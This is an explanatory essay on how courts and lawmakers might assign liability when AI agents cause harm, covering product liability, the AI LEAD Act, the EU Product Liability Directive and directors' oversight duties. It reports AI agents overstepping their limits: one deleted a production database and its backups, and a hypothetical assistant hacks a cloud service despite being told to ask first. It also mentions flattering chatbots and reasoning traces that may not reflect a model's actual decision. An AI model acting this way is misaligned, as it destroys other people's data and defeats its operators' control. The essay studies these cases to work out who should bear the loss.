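# Responsibility for acts and responsibility for decision frameworks when AI causes harm

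## What is the difference between answering for an act and answering for a decision framework?

When an AI system causes harm, courts and regulators can assign legal responsibility in two broad ways. Act-level responsibility depends on a particular act or decision and the state of mind or care behind it. Criminal law mostly works this way. Framework-level responsibility depends on the design, rules, training or safeguards that shape many decisions, which is how product liability and most safety regulation work. These labels are descriptive, not settled legal terms. The distinction is much older than AI, but it matters more with AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human approval of each step.

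Suppose a small business tells an AI agent to free up storage on a server. The server also holds the records of a second company, which never bought or used the agent and doesn't know it is running. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one that nobody has opened for a year, classifies it as leftover data and deletes it, along with the backup copy. The folder held the second company's customer records. Nobody had given the agent specific instructions about that folder.

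The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a similar case from April 2026. A coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. The incident also harmed the platform's customers, whose position is closer to that of the second company in the example.

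Suppose the second company sues. A court could ask whether this deletion was wrongful, which depends on who gave the instruction, what that person knew about the shared server, and whether a careful person would have checked first. Most of that evidence is in one afternoon's logs. Or the court could ask whether the system that allowed the deletion was badly designed. That requires much broader evidence, such as why the agent could reach another company's folders, whether it had to ask before an irreversible step, how its makers tested it, and how often other copies had done the same thing. The two questions can have different answers, because even an agent with good safeguards will delete the wrong folder now and then. If an agent can wipe any folder without asking, it is badly designed even if it happens to destroy nothing important.

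Legal scholars make a similar distinction in different terms. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts work that centres liability on "system-level defects and risk allocation" with its own proposal that courts reconstruct how a particular human and a particular AI system divided the planning of a task. It concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where no record of that interaction exists.

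Judges split in a comparable way in a contract case, *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A glitch at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had led a customer's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted the trades undone, which depended on whether the customer's side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. The minority looked at the trades and asked what any reasonable trader would have thought of them. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by a group of lawyers that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened, doubts that the majority's approach carries over to AI agents. The program in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent may make choices that no programmer considered.

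### The basic legal concepts

Under civil liability, a person answers to another party, usually by paying compensation, and the claimant normally has to show that the case is more likely true than not. Under criminal liability, a person faces punishment by the state, which has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes also require mens rea, a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Nobody in the storage example wanted the records gone, so a prosecutor would struggle from the start.

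Negligence is civil liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the standard it set, and so caused a loss that is not too remote. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under its rule, someone who brings an unusual and dangerous thing onto land is liable for the damage if it escapes. Some members of the IMDA group thought an escape was a useful analogy for an AI agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of calling AI agents "dangerous" in that sense.

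Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. This requires two legal persons, and an AI system is not a legal person. Mandagere (2026) concludes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that, under English law, nobody can be vicariously liable for what the AI itself did, though an employer can still be liable for an employee who used the AI wrongfully.

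*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a test for causation from legal theory, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the storage example, that set includes the instruction, the agent's access to the whole server, the missing confirmation step, and the training that made the agent treat old folders as rubbish. On these facts, removing any one of them would have saved the records. Several people are behind these causes, so a court needs a further ground, such as fault or a defect, to choose who pays. The paper distinguishes causal responsibility from legal liability, and an AI system can have only causal responsibility.

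Foreseeability limits liability to what a reasonable person could have anticipated. IMDA distinguishes between the risk of harm, the type of harm and the exact manner in which it came about. Whether a risk of harm was foreseeable bears on the duty of care, and whether the type of harm was foreseeable bears on which losses the claimant can recover. The exact manner generally does not matter, so the defence that "nobody could have predicted this" is weaker than it sounds. A firm that runs a trading agent may never imagine it stealing from other people's accounts, but financial loss is just the type of harm that trading agents cause. Similarly, lost data is a foreseeable result of giving software the power to delete, even if the way the agent settled on this folder was odd.

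IMDA admits that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it occurs, and that general-purpose agents may cause types of harm that nobody foresaw. Some of the group answered that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so whoever builds or uses one has foreseen the risk. That inference seems hasty, because if a general awareness that something might go wrong were enough, foreseeability would no longer limit responsibility.

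These concepts all concern liability after harm, but legislators can also make rules that apply before it. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of "high-risk" systems to assess risks, govern their data and arrange for human oversight before any harm occurs. Such rules nearly always address the framework, since there is no harmful act yet to examine, while liability can address either the act or the framework. The fewer such rules a country has, the more it relies on liability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, though experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents like those that broke into outside systems in 2026.

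### The chain from developer to third party

The developer is the company that trains the model. An application builder turns the model into a product by adding tools, permissions and standing instructions. An operator (some laws say "deployer") puts the product into use, and a user gives it tasks. In a small firm the operator and the user may be the same person. A third party is someone who neither bought nor used the system. IMDA's longer list has separate entries for suppliers of tools and platforms.

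In this chain, the developer shapes the model's basic behaviour but knows little about where it will be used. The operator, who knows exactly what the agent is for, can do little about how the model behaves. The companies can divide the risk among themselves by contract, but ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The second company in the storage example has no contract with any of them, so it has to rely on tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract) or on a statute.

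The user and the operator tend to answer for acts, and the developer and the application builder for decision frameworks. But an operator also sets a framework when it decides which folders its agents may access and who reviews what they did.

### What the court judges, and whether fault matters

The choice between judging the act and judging the framework is separate from the choice between requiring fault and imposing strict liability. Ordinary law has examples of every combination. In the table, "fault" means the fault of whoever has to pay.

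| | Fault matters | Fault does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **The court judges the act** | Negligence: a driver who runs a red light pays for the collision. | Vicarious liability: a delivery firm pays for its driver's careless collision, however well it chose and trained the driver. |
| **The court judges the framework** | Unsafe system of work: an employer pays because its procedures exposed staff to a danger that it should have removed. | Product liability: a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective appliance, even if it took reasonable care. |

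The table simplifies the law. The delivery firm can be liable however careful it was, but only if its driver did something wrong. Some tests for a defective design also depend on reasonableness, so product liability is not always fully strict.

Even careful writers treat the two choices as one. When IMDA compares liability regimes, it describes strict liability as requiring no fault, "but rather some defect which caused damage or harm". That describes product liability but not *Rylands v Fletcher*, which appears in the same paper and in which the mine owner did not need to show a defect in the reservoir. The difference would greatly affect what the second company has to prove. If liability is strict only for defects, the company still has to show what was wrong with the agent, whereas if liability is strict for the deletion itself, the company has to show only that the agent deleted its records.

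Sometimes the outcome of a case depends on whether liability requires fault, and it hardly matters whether the claim targets an act or a decision framework. The IMDA group worked through an example in which a user, Alice, asks a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her instructions require it to check with her before any high-impact action. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other customers' files in the process. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that this is a high-impact action, that Alice is asleep and that the class may soon be full. The group listed what each party in the chain controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it. It then raised the possibility that everyone had taken reasonable care and the break-in happened anyway. In that case, a negligence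 claim fails against all of them, whether it targets Alice's instruction or the developer's design, and only some form of strict liability would shift the loss from the victims.

### Why AI agents make the choice pressing

With most tools, a person chooses the harmful step and a court can start from that person, but often no one chooses the harmful step an AI agent takes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, which makes it hard to say that the user should have foreseen any one of them. Large tasks make this worse. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that spread work across thousands of subagents, leaving a chain of decisions that no human can easily reconstruct.

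Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they were still paying attention. But users who interrupt an agent are not choosing its steps, and an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

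Anthropic also examined 998,481 single actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That low rate is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in one sample from one company. Claude itself classified the actions, and the data stops in early 2026, so the figures are best read as rough and already dated.

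Judging a single act also achieves less when the same decision-maker operates at scale. A careless clerk can delete only the folders that clerk handles. A trained model runs in many products at once and makes millions of decisions, so if it tends to treat old folders as rubbish, it will do so wherever someone gives it the power to delete. A court that examines a single deletion may compensate one victim without addressing the tendency that caused it.

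This is, to a large extent, a strong reason to judge the framework. But a claimant then has to connect the harm to something in the design, which can be very hard with a trained model. Some of the IMDA group called it close to impossible, because the fault may lie in the quantity or variety of the training data, and nobody can say in general how much would have been enough. The agent's written reasoning is of limited help, since it may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

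The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from general-purpose AI. Victims can already turn to tort, contract and criminal law. But harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, operators and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. The report makes no policy recommendations.

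In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel with government backing, concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce also expects that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

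The two views conflict less than they seem to. The taskforce considered whether existing legal doctrines could cover these harms, and only where nobody caused them deliberately. The Safety Report's doubts are largely about whether a victim could find out and prove what happened. Most of the IMDA group thought both that existing law could handle many cases and that claimants would struggle to use it.

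The EU has tried to ease the problem of proof. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and creates a presumption of defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026.

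## How does product liability judge the design of an AI system?

Product liability does not require a contract between the victim and the maker, so a third party such as the second company in the storage example can sue the maker or seller of a defective product. In the United States, product liability is mostly judge-made state law. Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 2 divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

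A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like the one soft-drink bottle in a batch that leaves the factory cracked and explodes. The maker is liable no matter how careful its quality control was. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) contrasts this with flaws in the design or the warnings, which affect every unit on the market. For example, every saw built to a design that lacks a blade guard is dangerous. A warning is inadequate if the maker left out reasonable instructions that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

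Trained models seldom have manufacturing defects, because every copy of a model contains the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that produce the model's behaviour. A corrupted download might qualify. A claimant could also argue that an agent that wipes a stranger's records has a manufacturing defect, because it has departed from the behaviour its developer intended and described in published documents. A court that accepted this would make the developer strictly liable, with no inquiry into the design. But almost every design defect leads to behaviour the designer didn't intend, so almost every one would become a manufacturing defect. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks courts could extend the strict rule for manufacturing defects to AI systems that physically injure people, but this would be a change in the law.

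For AI systems, most of the argument is about design, because warnings have limited effect. A warning would do little for the second company, which would never see it. Under the Restatement's commentary, a maker who can reasonably build a safer product generally cannot rely on a warning instead. A notice under the chat box that the system can make mistakes would therefore not excuse the maker of an agent that can wipe a shared server without asking.

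### Consumer expectations and risk-utility

US courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for brakes that fail at low speed, since consumers know what brakes should do. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where a product's users can tell from everyday experience how safe it should be.

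It is hard to say what an ordinary user expects of an AI agent. Some people trust agents far too much, while others have read about deleted databases and expect similar failures. The test also perversely weakens consumers' claims as a product's failures become more notorious, because consumers come to expect less safety. It fits third parties badly too. Courts let bystanders sue, but the second company had no expectations of an agent it did not know about.

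The risk-utility test is the Restatement's preferred test for most design claims. As *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* describes it, the claimant has to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer, practical and economically feasible. The court weighs the alternative's disadvantages, such as expense or lost usefulness, against the harm it would have prevented.

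This is very close to negligence. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

For a product, B is the extra cost of the alternative design, and the right-hand side is the expected harm the alternative would prevent. If a safeguard costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, leaving it out is a defect. According to Dickinson, the resemblance developed gradually. Courts adopted strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century to spare victims from proving negligence, but claims about design and warnings have since moved back towards a negligence standard.

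The risk-utility test still differs from negligence because it judges the product rather than the defendant's conduct, so a shop that had no say in the design can be liable for selling it. In California, since *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can also shift the burden of proof to the maker, who must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. For someone suing an AI developer, this shift may matter more than the choice of formula, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

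Under either approach, "nobody else in the industry does it" is a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Hand observed that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device. If no AI company's agents asked before deleting files, that would be evidence of what is reasonable, but not conclusive evidence.

### The storage agent, priced per task

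In the storage example, suppose that one clean-up task in 10,000 ends with the agent deleting a stranger's records, and that the average loss is $20,000. The expected harm is then $2.00 per task. A confirmation step, which makes the agent ask before an irreversible deletion, costs $0.50 per task, mostly in the user's time. It prevents three quarters of the wrongful deletions, or $1.50 of expected harm per task. Because the step costs less than the harm it prevents, leaving it out is a design defect.

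That leaves $0.50 of expected harm. The maker could add a second safeguard, such as a separate model that checks who owns each folder. This would cost $0.60 per task and prevent $0.30 of the remaining harm. It costs more than it saves, so the law does not require it.

| Design | Cost of safeguards per task | Expected harm left per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
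| Confirmation step | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Confirmation step and ownership check | $1.10 | $0.20 | $1.30 |

The confirmation step alone gives the lowest total, and the risk-utility test encourages makers to choose it. But once the maker has added the step, its product is not defective, and the victims of the remaining harm get no compensation. Over a million tasks, that harm amounts to 25 deletions and $500,000 in losses, all of which fall on people who never used the agent. Only a rule that made the maker strictly liable for the agent's acts would shift those losses to the maker.

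A maker that leaves out the confirmation step doesn't necessarily pay for all the losses either, because each victim still has to prove causation by showing that the step would have prevented the deletion. If courts could perfectly identify the deletions the step would have prevented, the maker would pay $1.50 per task instead of $2.00. That is still three times what the step costs, so a maker that expects victims to sue and win has good reason to add it.

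These figures are invented, and the parties in a real case would dispute all of them. The confirmation step prevents three quarters of the deletions only if users read the prompts, and Anthropic's usage data suggests that many experienced users would switch them off. The cost would be much lower if the prompt appeared only before irreversible actions, since few agent actions appear to be irreversible. A developer with good logs could estimate these quantities fairly well, but an outside claimant would have to get the logs first.

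Even if the design was defective, the second company's product liability claim could fail because of the type of loss it suffered. US product liability generally covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial loss. It is unclear whether a court would treat deleted records as damaged property. If it did not, the company would have to rely on negligence, where similar limits on financial loss often apply.

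### Is an AI system a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also covers some things that people buy and use in a similar way, such as electricity. An AI model is software that usually runs on the developer's computers and often produces words. Courts have been wary of strict liability for words. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product.

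*Garcia v Character Technologies* was the first major test of product liability for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims proceed. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), Conway treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because the allegations focused on specific design features. The company argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. Conway held that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

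*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reads the ruling as treating an entire chatbot as a product. The narrower reading seems better, since Conway distinguished defects in the app from the ideas and expressions within it. That distinction is hard to make when the alleged harm consists of what the chatbot wrote. It would be easier for the storage agent, because deleting a folder doesn't express anything.

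The parties to *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents the family, still listed the case as active in a February 2026 update, so it may have formally ended later. The settlement makes an appeal ruling unlikely. The trial judge's decision on the motion to dismiss is influential but does not bind other courts.

Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. According to the National Law Review, a California state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge that year examined the platforms' features one at a time. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. That verdict suggests the product question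 matters somewhat less than the amount of argument about it implies, because a claimant who can prove carelessness may win without showing that the platform is a product. The label matters most to a claimant who cannot prove carelessness, or who wants to sue a seller that had no part in the design.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In its filings in the California cases, it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

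### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his "suicide coach". The complaint includes a strict product liability claim. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises it as a consumer-expectations claim that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

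Other families have brought similar claims. The lawyers in eight of these cases listed the features that they consider defective:

- a persistent memory that stores intimate details
- mannerisms that imitate human empathy
- "sycophancy", the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user
- prompts that keep a conversation going
- round-the-clock availability that can displace human relationships

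The list suits a risk-utility argument. A company can switch off a memory feature or end a conversation, so a claimant can describe the alternative design without discussing the model's weights. An alternative design is harder to describe for sycophancy, which comes largely from training.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026) joined *Raine* with eleven other cases and paused them all until a single judge could take over. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The proceedings have moved slowly since. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that Tech Justice Law and its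 co-counsel filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. To prove this, a state has to show what OpenAI told the public and that it was misleading, but it need not propose a better design. The complaints also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. This route is less useful for private victims because it depends on a public statement, not on whether the product injured them.

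### What counts as the design of a trained model?

A conventional program does what its programmers wrote, whereas a trained model acquires its behaviour through training, which adjusts its weights to do well on some objective, such as predicting the next word or earning high ratings from people. Nobody wrote a rule that old folders are rubbish, so the developer can object that the model's tendency to treat them that way is a by-product of training and not part of any design.

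Hilbert rejects this because people choose the objective, the training data, the safeguards and the setting in which a system runs, so every output results from somebody's decisions. One of Hilbert's examples is an American healthcare algorithm that gave sicker Black patients less access to extra care than White patients. The designers had set it to predict patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Nobody intended the bias, but predicting costs was a design decision in the ordinary sense, and predicting medical need was an obvious alternative.

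The storage agent is harder to judge because, although someone chose its objective and data too, no particular choice stands out as the mistake. Hilbert's argument shows that developers are responsible for the process that produced the tendency, but not that another process would have avoided it at a reasonable cost, which the risk-utility test requires. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative AI system makes its choices. If the developer can't trace a behaviour to a training decision, an outside expert will struggle to say which decision should have been different.

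Claimants will probably do best by proposing alternative designs outside the model, such as permissions, confirmation steps, monitoring and automatic stops. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over to the side of the road with the woman still underneath. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles over the manoeuvre. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that Waymo and Mobileye had publicly documented designs in which a vehicle comes to a safe stop after a collision and does not try to drive on. A claimant who made that comparison would not need to explain how the car's neural networks produced the decision to pull over.

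Comparing whole models is less promising. A claimant might show that a rival's agent deletes the wrong folder half as often on the same test. The developer would reply that the rival agent is slower, refuses more legitimate work, or came out after the sale. Timing matters because the Restatement judges a design by what was feasible when the maker sold the product, and the best available model may change every few months.

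Courts do not always require proof of a specific flaw. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone was careless. Product law similarly lets a court infer a defect from a malfunction. Dickinson cites the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. In 2013, a federal court in California let the cases proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify the precise software bug. The inference is weaker for AI agents because even a well-designed agent will occasionally delete the wrong folder, whereas a car that speeds up on its own is almost certainly defective.

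Dickinson also describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis that would avoid looking inside the model. An AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and machines that do the same task. This gives the parties something to measure, but it would excuse a better-than-average agent even if its maker had left out a $0.50 safeguard. It would also require data on harm rates, and Hilbert observes that no system yet tracks AI harms.

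### The AI LEAD Act, updates and fine-tuning

US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025 to settle several of these questions by statute. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) presents the act as a law that would classify AI systems as products, and quotes Hawley's comparison with a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

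The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data). The definition also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could no longer argue that a behaviour falls outside the design because nobody planned it.

Under the bill, a claimant could sue a developer on any of four grounds: lack of reasonable care in the design, lack of reasonable care over warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or the sale of a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The developer would be strictly liable on the last ground, even if it had "exercised all possible care". To win a design claim, the claimant would have to prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, unless the actual design was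 "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A product that breached an applicable safety rule would be defective, while compliance would count only as evidence in the developer's favour.

The Act attaches the alternative-design requirement to the reasonable-care ground and gives the strict-liability ground no test of its own for what makes a product defective. If claimants could use strict liability for bad designs without proving an alternative, few would bother with the reasonable-care ground. If they could not, strict liability would add little, since trained models seldom have manufacturing defects. A court would have to choose between these readings, and its choice would determine how strict the Act is.

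Under the bill, harm includes financial and reputational injury, and a claimant need not have bought anything from the developer. The second company could therefore recover its lost business as well as the value of its records.

Operators, which the bill calls deployers, would be much safer from liability. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and the misuse caused the harm. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss the deployer, provided the developer was a party to the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. In the storage example, the small business carelessly gave an agent access to a whole shared server. That is neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse, so the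 bill itself would not make the business liable. The second company might still have a negligence claim under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

The bill's approach to modification also affects who is liable for a model after it has changed hands. In product liability cases, courts traditionally judge a product as it was when sold, and later changes by someone else can relieve the maker of liability. That made sense for a product like a saw, but a developer may update a hosted model every few weeks, and an application builder may fine-tune it for a new purpose.

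Under the bill, a change counts as a substantial modification only if it alters the product's purpose, function, design or intended use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. If a business fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service and within the developer's rules, the developer would therefore usually remain responsible. The question is harder for models that anyone can download and alter, because their developers know that people will fine-tune them and that some will remove the safeguards. A claimant would argue that the developer anticipated this, and the developer would reply that it anticipated fine-tuning in general but not this particular misuse. Even if the developer lost that argument, the claimant would still have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it.

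The *AI LEAD Act* would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Developers would thus face the new rules for models they had already released.

### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Under the preamble, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

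A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. This is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to risk-utility, and the claimant does not have to prove an alternative design. Courts must take into account the product's cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. This defence could become a large exception for trained models, depending on how courts treat behaviour that no existing test would have revealed but that everyone knew was possible in general.

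The directive also changes how a victim proves a case. A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

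A broader presumption covers cases in which technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. This lower standard helps claimants significantly in countries whose courts normally require near certainty, but much less where the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not". The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

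Updates are less of a problem than under traditional American law. The manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise after release if they come from software updates, or missing security updates, within its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is legally treated as its manufacturer. A model built into an application counts as a component, so a victim may be able to claim from the developer of a defective model as well as from the application's builder.

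However, the directive would not help the second company, whose customer records the agent destroyed, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A private person who lost family photographs stored on the shared server would therefore have a claim. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. These limits would also exclude many of the losses that businesses suffer when an AI agent breaks into their systems.

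In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped such a company. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, for any type of victim and any type of damage. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault and showed that it was reasonably likely to have caused the AI system's output, courts would have presumed that it did unless the defendant rebutted the presumption.

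Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) argued in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* that the proposal's focus on fault and its limited scope were inadequate for systems that behave unpredictably, and that the EU should move towards strict liability. Under the proposal, claimants would still have had to show that somebody was careless, which is hard when the harmful behaviour emerged from training.

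In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Fault-based claims over AI therefore still fall under each member state's own law. If the second company were in Munich, it would have to prove fault and causation under ordinary German law, without the disclosure rules and presumptions that an individual with lost photographs could use.

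## When does a company answer for its safety rules and compliance programme?

In a product liability case, a company's internal safety rules are only evidence, because liability depends on whether the product was sound, however careful the maker was. Other laws deal directly with the rules and with the compliance programme, which is the training, monitoring, audits and channels for reporting wrongdoing that are meant to make people follow them. Shareholders, prosecutors and regulators enforce most of these laws. Victims mostly cannot, so the second company in the storage example would get no money under them, although a regulator's findings might help it prove carelessness in its own lawsuit.

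### Directors' duty to oversee legal risk

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors owe them. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that brings legal problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings.

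Either way, the shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for two decades nearly all such claims failed early.

*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to bring claims against directors for failing to oversee safety. Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people in 2015. The company had safety manuals and regular government inspections, but its board minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and managers had not passed on reports of contamination. The court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

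If a company makes little besides AI models, a court would probably treat control of those models as mission critical. If the board received no regular reports on how the models behaved, its directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. But directors who read the reports, discuss them and then make a terrible decision are usually safe from liability, because their duty is only to have and use a system of oversight.

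The duty also mainly concerns breaches of the law. In *Citigroup* (2009), a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that directors had missed the warning signs of the subprime mortgage crisis, because those signs concerned a business risk. Releasing a risky AI model breaks no law in many places, so the *Caremark* duty would have little application there. But if a law requires a developer to have a safety framework and makes it illegal to depart from it, the directors have to watch for departures.

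Shareholders bring *Caremark* claims on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. A third party whose records an AI agent deleted has no such claim, however negligent the board was.

### Credit at sentencing

A compliance programme can also reduce a convicted company's fine. Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines but need not follow them. Under the Guidelines, the calculation starts from a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that reflects the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge multiplies the base fine by a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which depend on the company's culpability score.

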